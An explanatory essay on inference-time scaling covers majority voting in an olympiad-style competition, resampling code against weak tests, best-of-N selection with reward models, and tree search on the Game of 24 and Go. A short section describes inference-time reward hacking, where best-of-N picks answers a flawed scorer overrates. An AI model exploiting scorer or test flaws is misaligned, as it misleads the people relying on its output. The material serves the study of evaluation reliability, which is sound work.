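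In 21 runs with identical settings, the system scored between 34 and 42 out of 50, averaging 39.3. The organisers estimated the same model's coverage at about 45.5 problems with 20 attempts and about 49 with 100. The average is the right score to compare with these estimates, because the 42 was the best of many runs. The gap of nearly ten problems between the average and the 100-attempt estimate gives only a rough idea of what voting loses, because the estimates are for the competition's private problems, while Nitarach's scores come from the leaderboard, which probably used a separate public set. Part of the gap also comes from the number of attempts, since eight attempts will sometimes miss an answer that a hundred would find.

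No contestant reached the 47 points needed for the main prize. In the talk *Easy to Guess, Hard to Verify*, Nakago (2026), a participant from the company Sakana AI, attributes this to the gap between coverage and voting. Nakago contrasts the competition's problems with factoring a large number, where anyone can check a proposed answer by multiplying the factors. A five-digit answer to an olympiad problem cannot be checked this way, and most people could not tell whether it was right even if they had the full solution.

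Chance also had a large effect on the rankings. The problems arrived one at a time in random order, so a program had to decide how long to spend on each without knowing what would follow. Nakago argues that, because only the top scores won prizes, a system with erratic results had a better chance of winning one than a system with a slightly higher average and less variation.

### Different prompts for different voters

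If a model's attempts share the same mistakes, it seems natural to have the model approach the problem in different ways. Nitarach wrote several alternative prompts for this purpose. One told the model to start with small cases and look for a pattern, another to work backwards from the conditions on the answer, and a third to classify the problem before choosing a technique. The program divided the eight attempts among the prompts.

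| Prompts for the eight attempts | Score out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Original prompt for all eight | 39.3 (average of 21 runs) |
| Five original, one of each alternative | 40 |
| Three original, five divided among the alternatives | 40 |
| Two of each | 38 |
| Small cases for all eight | 37 |
| Working backwards for all eight | 39 |
| Classifying first for all eight | 36 |

Two of the three prompt mixtures scored slightly higher than the original prompt's average, so the results don't support Nitarach's conclusion that more variety steadily makes results worse. Each mixture had only one run, and identical runs of the original system differed by as much as eight points. A single run can be misleading. Another prompt, which told the model to start by writing code, scored 41 at first, then 38 and 34. These trials found no benefit from varied prompts, but they were too few to detect a gain or loss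 of a point or two.

Nitarach's explanation is that sampling at high temperature already makes the attempts' errors independent, which leaves nothing for different prompts to improve. The evidence offered is a set of 19 estimated correlations between attempts at the same problem, all of them negative. But the formula used could not have given anything else. If *v* of *N* votes are right and $\hat p = v/N$, the estimate is

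$$\hat\rho = \frac{\dfrac{v(v-1)}{N(N-1)} - \hat p^{\,2}}{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)} = -\frac{1}{N-1}$$

The number of correct votes cancels out, so the result is always −0.143 with eight votes and −0.5 with three. The 19 estimates therefore depend only on how many votes there were and don't measure whether the errors were independent.

The explanation may still be partly right, since success rates in Bay and Yearick's log hardly varied between sessions. But independent attempts can produce the same wrong answer most often, just as independent rolls of a loaded die land mostly on the same number. To raise the limit on voting, a new prompt would have to make the right answer more common than any wrong one on problems where it wasn't already. A prompt that only changes the wording of the reasoning will not do that, and a prompt poorly suited to the problem may make a wrong answer the most common where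 the right one was before.

Wang and colleagues had already found that voting among answers to varied prompts raised accuracy only slightly, while voting among randomly sampled answers to one prompt raised it far more. Google's LaMDA, with 137 billion weights, scored 17.1% on GSM8K with one answer. A vote among three differently written prompts gave 18.6%, and a vote among 40 orderings of the same worked examples gave 19.2%. A vote among 40 sampled solutions from a single prompt gave 27.7%. The model answered the varied prompts at temperature zero, without random sampling, so those answers differed only because the prompts did.

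Bay and Yearick predict that settings which spread a model's answers more widely will raise the limit. They have published a plan to test this with different temperatures and prompts but have not carried it out. Nitarach's single runs at other temperatures show no sign of this effect. The system scored 38 at a temperature of 0.5, 40 at 0.8 and 37 at 1.2, all within the range of the 21 runs at 1.0.

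### More votes in the same five hours

The competition also shows that extra votes can reduce accuracy for a practical reason. Nitarach ran gpt-oss-20b, a smaller model from the same family, with different numbers of votes. It averaged 28.3 over three runs with three votes, and 31.0 over three runs with eight votes (35, 28 and 30). It scored 26 in a single run with 32 votes.

This is not a clear example of a vote settling on wrong answers. The program had an average of 342 seconds per problem however many attempts it made, and all the attempts shared one chip, so with 32 attempts each had less time to finish its reasoning. Nitarach attributes the drop to this lack of time, and estimates that single-attempt accuracy fell from 61% to 52%. Chance may also have contributed, since one of the runs with eight votes scored only two points more.

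The 61% and 52% are also estimates, which Nitarach worked out backwards from the final scores, assuming that every problem was equally hard and that the right answer needed an outright majority. The same calculation gives 69% for gpt-oss-120b. If that model had a 69% chance on every problem, 20 attempts at each would almost certainly have solved all 50 at least once, but the organisers estimated 45.5. A model that is nearly always right on most problems and rarely right on the others fits both figures better.

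The choice of model mattered more than anything Nitarach changed about the voting. With eight votes each, gpt-oss-120b averaged 8.3 points more than gpt-oss-20b. Results from earlier rounds of the competition suggest the same, although the problems were different. The 2024 winner scored 29 out of 50 with 48 attempts per problem and the 2025 winner scored 34 with 64 attempts, while the best leaderboard score in 2026 was 46.

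### Choosing without counting

Some contestants tried to get past the limit by having a model read the attempts. GenSelect, a method from Nvidia's winning team in 2025, has a model compare several solutions and pick the one it judges best. Another method, recursive self-aggregation, gives a model several earlier attempts and asks for an improved solution, then repeats this with the results. Nakago mentions reports that enough rounds can bring accuracy close to coverage. Such methods can select a well-argued minority answer, which counting final answers cannot do. They depend on the model being better at recognising a good solution than at producing one.

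Counting matching answers is impossible at the IMO itself because contestants must write proofs, which have no final number to compare and rarely match even when they are correct. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system, based on Nvidia's Nemotron models, that officially took part in the 2026 IMO. The system searched for proofs in rounds and used a selection panel to decide which to submit. The official graders gave it 30 of 42 points, one more than the gold-medal threshold.

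That is well short of the best result on those problems. Agence France-Presse reported in July 2026 that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI had all scored 42 when an investor, Deedy Das, gave them the same questions. The Nemotron system's lost points show where selection can fail without an exact checker. Its panel approved a proof for each of the six problems within the first 100 minutes, but only four of those proofs earned the full seven points, and the other two earned one point each.

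## Resampling code until it passes the tests

Programs are easier to check than olympiad answers, because anyone can run them. A model can keep writing programs until one passes a set of tests. But tests cover only some of the possible inputs, so a wrong program can pass. One task in HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python exercises, is to return only the positive numbers in a list. CodeGen-6B, an early coding model, wrote a function that also dropped the decimals, turning 2.5 into 2. The function passed because the tests for that task contained only whole numbers.

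Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured how much such false positives limit repeated attempts. They had models make at least 200 attempts at each task in HumanEval and 50 at each task in MBPP, another set of simple Python tasks. They accepted programs that passed the benchmark's ordinary tests, but counted them as correct only if they also passed the far larger test sets of HumanEval+ and MBPP+. Removing tasks with faulty or contradictory tests left 150 HumanEval tasks and 321 MBPP tasks.

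### The ceiling on one task

Let *a* be the chance that one attempt at a task is correct and passes the tests, and *w* the chance that it is wrong and passes anyway. For attempt *k* to be the first to pass and also correct, the *k* − 1 attempts before it must all fail the tests, so its probability is $(1-a-w)^{k-1}a$. Adding these up over *N* attempts gives

$$\text{accuracy}(N) = \frac{a}{a+w}\,\Big[1-(1-a-w)^N\Big]$$

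The bracket is the chance that any program passes within *N* attempts, and it approaches 1 as *N* grows. The fraction is the chance that an accepted program is correct. It does not depend on *N*, so accuracy cannot exceed it however many attempts are made. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves that the same formula holds for a random choice among all the accepted programs, so continuing after the first acceptance and then choosing at random does not improve accuracy.

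Suppose that 20% of a model's attempts are correct and pass, and another 10% are wrong and pass:

| Attempts allowed | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns a correct program | 20% | 34% | 55% | 65% | 67% |
| Returns a wrong program | 10% | 17% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| Returns nothing | 70% | 49% | 17% | 3% | 0% |

More attempts make it more likely that the user gets a program, but the fraction of accepted programs that are correct stays at two thirds. A stronger model that is right 80% of the time on its first attempt therefore beats this one, however many attempts this one gets. In general, a weak model can't match a strong one by resampling if the strong model's single-attempt accuracy is higher than the fraction of the weak model's accepted programs that are correct.

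Tests that reject correct programs also lower the maximum accuracy that resampling can reach. If the tests in this example rejected half of the correct programs, only half of the accepted programs would be correct. If the tests never accepted an incorrect program, rejecting correct ones would only increase the number of attempts needed.

### Weak models and weak tests

Weaker models' accepted programs were wrong more often, and the relation was nearly linear across several model families. Many models had ceilings below GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy. The ceilings are uncertain for the weakest models, because the main estimates leave out tasks on which a model never passed the tests. Cohere's Command Light still had many such tasks after 1,000 attempts at each.

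Weaker models would have lower ceilings even if the tests caught every model's mistakes equally well, because they write more wrong programs for each correct one. If 10% of wrong programs pass, a model that is right 90% of the time has a ceiling of 99%, while one that is right 20% of the time has a ceiling of 71%. Stroebl and colleagues speculate that weaker models understand the tasks less well and so write fragile programs that pass because of gaps in the tests, which would lower their ceilings further.

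Iyengar's analysis of the same HumanEval data also counts against their explanation. Of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, 1.5% passed the ordinary tests, compared with 31% of GPT-4o's. Iyengar presents this as a replication, but the two results concern different quantities. The tests catch a smaller share of a stronger model's mistakes, but the programs they accept from it are more reliable because it makes fewer mistakes.

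Most of the difference between models came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of the 321 MBPP tasks, fewer than 90% of accepted programs were correct. Iyengar found a similar concentration in CodeContests after running 80,403 programs. The public tests for most problems accepted no wrong programs, but those for a few problems accepted many.

Some of the programs counted as wrong would do little harm. One raised an error when given an empty list, but the larger test set required it to return an empty list. The task description was arguably ambiguous about this case. Another program was too slow on large inputs. Stroebl and colleagues expect ambiguous tasks to affect strong and weak models alike, but they did not test this.

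### When a wrong program is worse than none

On a single task, the formula never gives lower accuracy for more attempts. More attempts can still do harm if a wrong program is worse for the user than no program, for instance because it introduces a security hole. Stroebl and colleagues gave a correct program a value of 1, no program a value of 0, and a wrong program a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8. They ignored the cost of computation. The best number of attempts was often below ten. With a penalty of 4, it was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted. With lower penalties, the Code Llama and Command models did best with many more attempts, a difference the researchers could not explain.

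Later attempts are riskier because the easy tasks drop out first. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified model based on Llama 3.1 8B's results. In it, 58% of tasks are easy, with an 87% chance of a correct program on each attempt, and the rest are hard, with a 13% chance. The tests pass every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. These figures give the following chances for a task drawn at random:

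| Attempt | First to pass, and correct | First to pass, but wrong | Wrong share of those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% | 16% |
| 2 | 8.5% | 6.1% | 42% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.9% | 58% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 2.5% | 62% |

If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, it is worth making a second attempt but not a third. If the harm is more than about five times the benefit, even the first attempt does more harm than good on average.

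The ceiling formula applies to any model and any tests, but the measured numbers may not hold in current practice. Stroebl and colleagues' paper appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, but its models date from 2024 or earlier, and each task requires one short function. People wrote the tests for those tasks, whereas users often have no tests and must ask a model to write them. Model-written tests can reject correct programs as well as accept wrong ones.

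### Choosing the highest score

When a scorer replaces tests, a common method is *best-of-N*, in which the model makes *N* attempts and the user gets the one the scorer grades highest. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), an early experiment on school mathematics, found that accuracy rose up to 400 attempts per problem and then began to fall.

Accuracy can fall because the scorer often gives the highest grade to an answer it overrates. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. The winner's error is likely to grow with the number of bidders.

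An invented example shows how a rare mistake can come to dominate. Suppose half of a model's answers are right and get a score of 8. Another 49% are wrong and get 5. The last 1% are wrong but have some feature that the scorer overrates, and get 9. Best-of-*N* returns a right answer if the candidates include at least one right answer and none of the overrated ones, which has probability $0.99^N - 0.49^N$:

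| Candidates | 1 | 6 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 93% | 85% | 53% | 8% |

Suppose instead that a program used the same scores to accept every answer scoring at least 8, then returned one of them at random. Accuracy would approach 0.50/0.51, or 98%. The overrated answers are only a small share of the accepted answers, but they are all of the answers with the highest scores. Iyengar proves that, in general, the accuracy of best-of-*N* approaches the share of right answers among those with the highest possible scores as *N* grows.

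Scorers used in practice are not necessarily least reliable when they give their highest scores. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software issues, Iyengar found that returning the highest-scored of 2 to 16 attempts worked better than accepting attempts that scored above a fixed threshold, for every threshold tried.

With a poor scorer, though, accuracy can fall sharply as candidates are added. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) used a small scorer, OASST, to choose among answers from Llama-3.2-3B. Accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 candidates. On BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. They also report a peak of only 11.5% on MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH problems. That looks too low, since the smaller Llama-3.2-1B averaged about 27% on single attempts at such problems in Bay and Yearick's log. Something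 other than selection, such as the way answers were extracted, may have lowered the scores outside GSM8K.

### Limiting the damage

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, bound how fast the damage from a scorer's errors can grow with the number of candidates, *N*. Let ε be the scorer's root-mean-square error on the answers a model normally gives. A particular answer has only *N* chances to appear, so best-of-*N* can return it at most *N* times as often as a single attempt would. The mean squared error on the returned answers is therefore at most *N*ε², and the typical error at most $\sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon$. More candidates also make it more likely that a good answer is among them, and the loss from not having one shrinks roughly as 1/*N*. The best *N* balances these two effects. Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which the loss grows as fast as $\sqrt{N}$.

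Their alternative is to choose at random among the candidates, giving more weight to those whose scores exceed a threshold. A fixed setting caps how much more often the procedure can return an answer than the model would give it in one attempt. Because the cap stays the same as *N* grows, extra candidates cannot make the scorer's rare mistakes ever more influential. They compared the two rules on GSM8K with a small Microsoft model, Phi-3-Mini, and up to 8,192 candidates. The table shows the change in accuracy relative to the model's ordinary answers:

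| Scorer | Weights | Highest score | Capped choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ArmoRM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

The cap prevented a loss with the worst scorer and made little difference with the two best ones. The comparison somewhat favours the cap, because the researchers used the best setting for each case. Even so, changing the scorer had a much larger effect than changing the rule.

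Yu and colleagues instead lower the scores of unfamiliar answers. They train a small network to predict the scorer's internal activity on the model's typical answers. Its predictions are worse for unusual answers, so they subtract its error from the score. Accuracy on GSM8K then peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% with 512 candidates. But choosing the answer with the smallest prediction error, without using the score, gave 80.3% with 512 candidates, compared with 71.5% for the score alone. On BigBench-Hard and MATH-500, using the prediction error alone beat combining it with the score. Much of the improvement may therefore come from relying less on a bad scorer.

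Another remedy is to stop sampling before accuracy falls. Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, true quality either keeps moving in one direction as *N* grows or reverses only once. A developer who has a sample of answers whose quality is known can therefore look for the peak and fix *N* there. Halder and Pehlevan (2026, *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*) find that, in a simplified mathematical model, more candidates always help if the scorer is accurate enough, and that otherwise there is a finite best number. Choosing less strictly by score widens the range of scorers for which more candidates keep helping. They also observed a finite best number in experiments with small language models on GSM8K.

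### Raising the ceiling

Better tests would help, and Stroebl and colleagues agree that more accurate checkers are important. In the example with 20% correct attempts, halving the share of attempts that are wrong but pass, from 10% to 5%, raises the ceiling from 67% to 80%. The weak model could then match the stronger one. *T1* (2025) proves a similar result for best-of-*N*. In a simple case where half of the answers are right, a checker that catches more wrong answers gives higher accuracy for any *N* above one.

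The less often a model succeeds, the stricter the tests must be, so resampling needs the best tests on the problems where it could add the most. *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) describes artificial checkers for programming problems that reject about 25%, 50% or 75% of wrong programs. If a model is right on 20% of attempts and every correct program passes, resampling with these checkers could raise its accuracy to at most 25%, 33% and 50%, respectively. Reaching 80% would require tests that let through at most one wrong program in 16. For a model that is right once in a thousand attempts, reaching 80% would require tests that let through at most one in about 4,000.

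Extra computation can also go into checking answers, but repeated checks help only if they don't all make the same mistakes. Iyengar compared one verdict from a language-model judge, chosen at random from a pool of eight, with the majority of nine such verdicts. On MATH-500, the additional verdicts made almost no difference to accuracy, because a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the judges' errors overlapped less, so nine verdicts raised accuracy by 4.8 points with 64 attempts per question.

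Better scorers bring slower gains. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, consider a scorer trained on *M* comparisons between pairs of answers. In their model, the average improvement in true quality from using it is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where σ is the spread of quality among answers, *p* is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question, and *K* measures how far selection departs from the model's usual answers. For best-of-*N*, *K* is roughly log *N*. If *p* is 1 and *K* is large, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises this limit by only about 38%. The same pattern fitted their experiments closely, although they measured "true" quality with a larger scorer rather than with people.

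Choosing differently among the accepted programs could also exceed the ceiling without better tests. If a task has only one valid output per input, all correct programs behave alike, so a user could run the accepted programs on new inputs and keep the largest group whose outputs agree. In the example where two thirds of accepted programs are correct, this vote would almost always succeed, given enough attempts. It would fail on tasks where accepted programs that share one particular mistake outnumber the correct ones. Stroebl and colleagues did not test combining a vote with test filtering, but *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* reports a related result for mathematics, where a vote among the three to five highest-scored of 100 candidate answers worked best.

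## Tree search on the Game of 24, and why Go was different

Tree search evaluates unfinished answers, unlike the tests and scorers in the previous section, which evaluated finished ones. A program can therefore drop a bad beginning before the model uses tokens to complete it. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tried this with OpenAI's GPT-4 on a puzzle called the Game of 24.

In the Game of 24, the player gets four numbers and must use each exactly once to make 24 by addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is (13 − 9) × (10 − 4). Yao and colleagues used 100 fairly hard puzzles from a website that ranks 1,362 puzzles by how long people take to solve them.

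An ordinary program solves the puzzle easily. Each step replaces two numbers with the result of one operation. Four numbers form six pairs, and each pair allows up to six results, because order matters in subtraction and division. That makes 36 possible first steps, then 18 second steps and 6 last ones, or at most

$$36 \times 18 \times 6 = 3{,}888$$

sequences to try. The experiment therefore tested whether a language model could guide such a search with its own proposals and judgements.

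### One search

For 4, 9, 10 and 13, the search goes as follows:

1. The program asks GPT-4 for possible next steps. The list might include 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10, and 4 + 9 = 13, which leaves 10, 13 and 13.
2. For each step, it asks GPT-4 three times whether the remaining numbers can reach 24. The allowed ratings are "sure", "maybe" and "impossible".
3. It keeps the five steps with the best ratings and discards the others.
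4. It repeats this from each of the five. From 4, 4 and 10, for example, the step 10 − 4 = 6 leaves 4 and 6, and 4 × 6 = 24.

GPT-4 bases its ratings on quick trial calculations and on whether the numbers are roughly the right size to reach 24. It can rate 5, 5 and 14 "sure" because they add up to 24, and 1, 2 and 3 "impossible" because they are too small.

Only 7 of the 36 possible first steps from 4, 9, 10 and 13 can still lead to 24, and 4 + 9 is not one of them. A model that writes its solution from left to right has to continue from whichever first step it writes. About 60% of GPT-4's ordinary step-by-step attempts had already failed after the first step. Tree search lets the program immediately abandon the 10, 13 and 13 left by 4 + 9. The program can also try several continuations from the 4, 4 and 10 left by 13 − 9, whereas separate attempts would each have to find 13 − 9 again.

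### Was the comparison fair?

| Method | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| One answer without written steps | 7.3% |
| One attempt with written steps | 4.0% |
| Vote among 100 attempts with written steps | 9.0% |
| Up to ten revisions, with an exact check of each answer | 27% |
| Coverage of 100 answers without written steps | 33% |
| Coverage of 100 attempts with written steps | 49% |
| Tree search, keeping one partial solution per step | 45% |
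| Tree search, keeping five | 74% |

The 4% comes from one short attempt and the 74% from a long search, so the 49% is a much fairer baseline. The search still beats it by 25 points. The 49% is even generous, because coverage counts a puzzle as solved if any attempt is correct, while the published search algorithm returns a single expression. Voting does badly here partly because a puzzle can have several correct expressions, which split the vote.

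Keeping five partial solutions instead of one raised the success rate by 29 percentage points, so GPT-4's top-rated step was often a dead end. GPT-4's proposals mattered more than its ratings. When GPT-4 proposed the steps and the weaker GPT-3.5 rated them, the search solved 64% of the puzzles. With the roles reversed, it solved 31%, and with GPT-3.5 in both roles, it solved 19%.

The search cost more per puzzle than the 100 attempts with written steps, $0.74 against $0.47, even though it wrote fewer tokens, about 5,500 against 6,700. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) counts about 70 partial solutions per puzzle, and GPT-4 had to read a prompt to rate each one. Yet Yao and colleagues list only 1,400 tokens read per puzzle. At OpenAI's prices then, $0.03 per thousand tokens read and $0.06 per thousand written, the total would have been $0.37.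 About 14,000 tokens read would match the reported cost, so the 1,400 is probably missing a zero. The same $0.74 would have bought about 157 separate attempts, which would probably have solved somewhat more than 49% of the puzzles but were unlikely to reach 74%.

All these scores date from May 2023, when GPT-4's step-by-step attempts averaged 67 tokens. Reasoning models now do much of this searching within a single answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model R1, describes how the model learned in training to check its steps, backtrack and try alternatives. On the hardest competition problems, R1 wrote more than 18,000 tokens, about as many as 270 of GPT-4's attempts at the Game of 24, and it could use what it had already ruled out. A current model that can run Python can also write a program to try all 3,888 sequences. The Game of 24 should therefore no longer require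 an external search program.

### When the judge discards a good step

Yao and colleagues also tried small crosswords, with five words across and five down. The program filled in one word at a time and went back whenever GPT-4 classified a remaining clue as impossible to fill. This solved 4 of 20 puzzles (20%), while ordinary prompting, averaged over ten attempts per puzzle, solved at most 1%. But GPT-4 sometimes rejected correct grids because it failed to identify a rare word as valid. For example, it labeled "agend", an obsolete form of "agendum", as a misspelling of "agenda".

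When the program ignored these rejections, it found complete solutions to four puzzles, three of which the normal search had failed to solve within its limit of 100 steps. But the share of words it got right fell from 60% to 41.5%, because it wasted many steps on hopeless grids. The rejections therefore helped on average, even though they prevented the search from finding some solutions.

Such mistakes matter more as solutions get longer. Suppose a solution takes *d* steps, with only one right choice at each, and the model proposes the right choice half the time. A single attempt succeeds with probability $0.5^d$. A search can ask for proposals until the right one appears. Suppose its judge rejects every wrong step but also discards the right one with probability *m*, and never changes its verdict. The search then succeeds with probability $(1-m)^d$:

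| Number of steps | 3 | 10 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 12.5% | 0.1% | under 0.0001% |
| 1,000 attempts with an exact check of the answers | over 99.9% | 62% | under 0.0001% |
| Search, judge discards 1% of right steps | 97% | 90% | 74% |
| Search, judge discards 10% of right steps | 73% | 35% | 4% |

At ten steps, the search with the poorer judge needs at most about 20 proposals on average, while a thousand separate attempts take 10,000 steps. But more computation can't raise the search's success rate above 35%, whereas the chance of success keeps rising with more separate attempts. By 30 steps, the search has lost nearly all of what a perfect judge would have gained. The judge also has to be better than the model it is judging. If the model got 95% of its steps right, a single attempt at ten steps without search would succeed 60% of the time, so this search would lower its success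 rate.

In most problems, a wrong rating does less harm because there are several good routes. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, the puzzle becomes unsolvable only if the judge discards all seven good first steps. Repeating the ratings also helps if the errors vary from one rating to the next, but it won't help with a word the model hasn't learned.

Hariri and colleagues call a test of partial solutions *sound* if it rejects only those that no continuation could make correct. Discarding the partial solutions a test rejects is safe only if the test is sound, and trained scorers generally aren't guaranteed to be. A short program could test soundly in the Game of 24 by trying every way to combine the remaining numbers, but it would also solve the puzzle.

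### GPT-4 as its own checker

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) measured how well GPT-4 judges finished answers to the same 100 Game of 24 puzzles, graph colouring problems, and two planning tasks. In Blocksworld, the solver must find a sequence of moves that rearranges stacks of blocks. Mystery Blocksworld is the same task with the words disguised.

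In one setup, GPT-4 answered, checked its own answer, and tried again if it found a fault, for up to 15 rounds. In another, an exact checker replaced GPT-4's own check and reported the first error. In a third, GPT-4 made separate attempts at the unchanged question until the exact checker accepted one.

| Task | One answer | GPT-4 checks itself | Exact checker reports first error | 15 separate attempts, exact checker | 25 separate attempts, exact checker |
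|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% | 28% | 42% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 40% | 44% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% | 68% | 72% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 8% | 9% | 14% |

GPT-4 did worse on three of the four tasks when it checked its own work. In a separate test of its checking, it rejected 96% of correct colourings and 97% of correct Mystery Blocksworld plans, so the loop kept replacing right answers with wrong ones.

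On the Game of 24, GPT-4 rejected 21% of correct expressions and accepted 10% of wrong ones. Only about 5 in 100 of its own answers were right, so at those rates it would accept about 4 right answers and 10 wrong ones out of every hundred. The loop of criticism and revision did even worse. Stechly and colleagues point out that GPT-4's criticisms were often mistaken and could mislead its later answers.

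They conclude that the content of the feedback hardly matters, and that the gains come from having enough guesses and an exact checker. Their results support this for graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, but not for Blocksworld, where GPT-4 solved 60% of problems when told only that its plan was wrong and 87% when told the first error. Separate attempts used fewer input tokens than these conversations because the prompt did not grow with each round.

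The same model was thus a poor checker of finished answers but a useful judge of partial solutions in Yao and colleagues' search. One wrong verdict from a checker can end the process with a bad answer or throw away a good one. The search could tolerate more mistakes, because GPT-4 rated each partial solution three times and only had to place one good one among the best five.

### How accurate must the judge be?

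*When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (Chen, White and colleagues, 2024) compared tree search with re-ranking, which is best-of-*N* with a language model as the scorer. Meta's CodeLlama-13B wrote database queries for the Spider and Bird benchmarks and Python programs for GSM8K's word problems. Each step in the tree search was one clause of a query or one line of Python. To score a step, the search had the model finish the solution several times and used the highest score among those completions.

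They first simulated judges of different quality by randomly inverting the true score. When the score was right 80% of the time or less, tree search did worse than re-ranking. At 90%, its results improved sharply and it began to outperform re-ranking. Tree search is probably this sensitive to errors because each step gets the score of its best-rated completion, so one overrated completion is enough to send the search down the wrong path.

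Then they tried real judges, measuring accuracy as the share of pairs in which the judge scored the right program above the wrong one. GPT-3.5's accuracy on Spider was 67%, rising to 90% when it was also given whether each query ran and what it returned. Yet with this more accurate judge, tree search solved 66% of the Spider questions and re-ranking solved 67%. The judge's accuracy on a fixed set of programs evidently did not fully carry over to the programs generated during the search.

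Even with a perfect judge, tree search had only a modest advantage over re-ranking, scoring 76.2% against 71.0% on Spider and 29.3% against 27.0% on Bird. Chen and colleagues found the difference on Bird too small to rule out chance. Tree search was also much slower. On Bird, with the most accurate of the judges that had access to query results, it took 263 seconds per question, while re-ranking took 18.

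The 90% accuracy threshold for tree search comes from one small model and one way of scoring steps, though *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) still lists it as a requirement. Yao and colleagues' search beat 100 separate attempts by 25 percentage points, using a judge that Stechly and colleagues measured as 87% accurate on finished Game of 24 expressions.

### Monte Carlo tree search

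Game-playing programs had for years used a more flexible kind of tree search called *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds its tree through many simulations. Each simulation follows the tree from the current position to a position the search has not yet examined, estimates how good that position is, and uses the estimate to update the average value of every move along the way.

AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 program for the board game Go, used one neural network to suggest moves and estimate the chance of winning. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), it followed at each position *s* the move *a* with the highest value of

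$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

*Q* is the average value of the move so far, *P* is the probability the network initially gave it, *N* is the number of simulations that have followed it, and *c* is a constant. The second term favours moves that the search has tried less often. Suppose *c* is 1 and the network gave a move a probability of 1%. If no simulation has tried the move, the second term is 0.1 after 100 simulations and 1 after 10,000. A long enough search will therefore try even a move that looked bad at first, whereas Yao and colleagues' program never returned to a step it had discarded.

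*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) estimates how much search adds to KataGo, a later program of the same kind. On the Elo scale, a 400-point lead means expected odds of ten to one in favor of the stronger player. Without search, KataGo's network was rated about 2,738, the level of a weak professional. Eight simulations per move raised its rating to about 3,063, and 512 raised it to about 4,500, over 600 points above the best human player. The total gain of 1,762 points means that KataGo with 512 simulations would be favored by about 25,000 to one over the same network without search. Between 8 and 512 simulations, each doubling added about 240 points. These figures assume that rating differences between versions of KataGo carry over to the human scale.

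### The same search on text

In *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026) tested this method on the Game of 24 and GSM8K using Llama 2, a Meta model with 7 billion weights. They first trained the model on examples of each task, then trained a value network to predict whether a partial solution would lead to a correct answer. The baseline was best-of-32, with the same value network choosing the answer.

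| Method | Game of 24: tokens | Game of 24: accuracy | GSM8K: tokens | GSM8K: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-32 | 2,500 | 54.1% | 3,500 | 53.4% |
| Tree search, small budget | 200–2,000 | 74.4% | 500–2,000 | 56.0% |
| Tree search, medium budget | 2,000–4,000 | 84.3% | 6,000–8,000 | 56.7% |
| Tree search, large budget | 4,000–6,000 | 82.9% | 16,000–18,000 | 53.6% |
| Modified search, large budget | 4,000–6,000 | 85.3% | 16,000–18,000 | 58.4% |

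Using a similar number of tokens, tree search beat 32 separate attempts by 30 points on the Game of 24. Part of this lead comes from using a value network to choose among the attempts. Game of 24 answers can be checked exactly, which would have caught any right answers the network missed. On GSM8K, the small search scored 2.6 points higher than best-of-32 with fewer tokens.

The standard search got worse with larger budgets. Ugadiarov and colleagues found that in the failed cases it had used most of its simulations on a few steps and too few on better ones. Their modified version divides simulations evenly among the candidates for the next step, drops the worse half, and repeats. With 8 candidates and 24 simulations, it runs one simulation for each candidate, then two for each of the best four, then four for each of the best two. It also adds random noise when choosing the candidates. With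 these changes, accuracy kept rising with the budget. The standard search's drop in accuracy on the Game of 24 was small compared with the variation between settings, but its drop on GSM8K was clearer.

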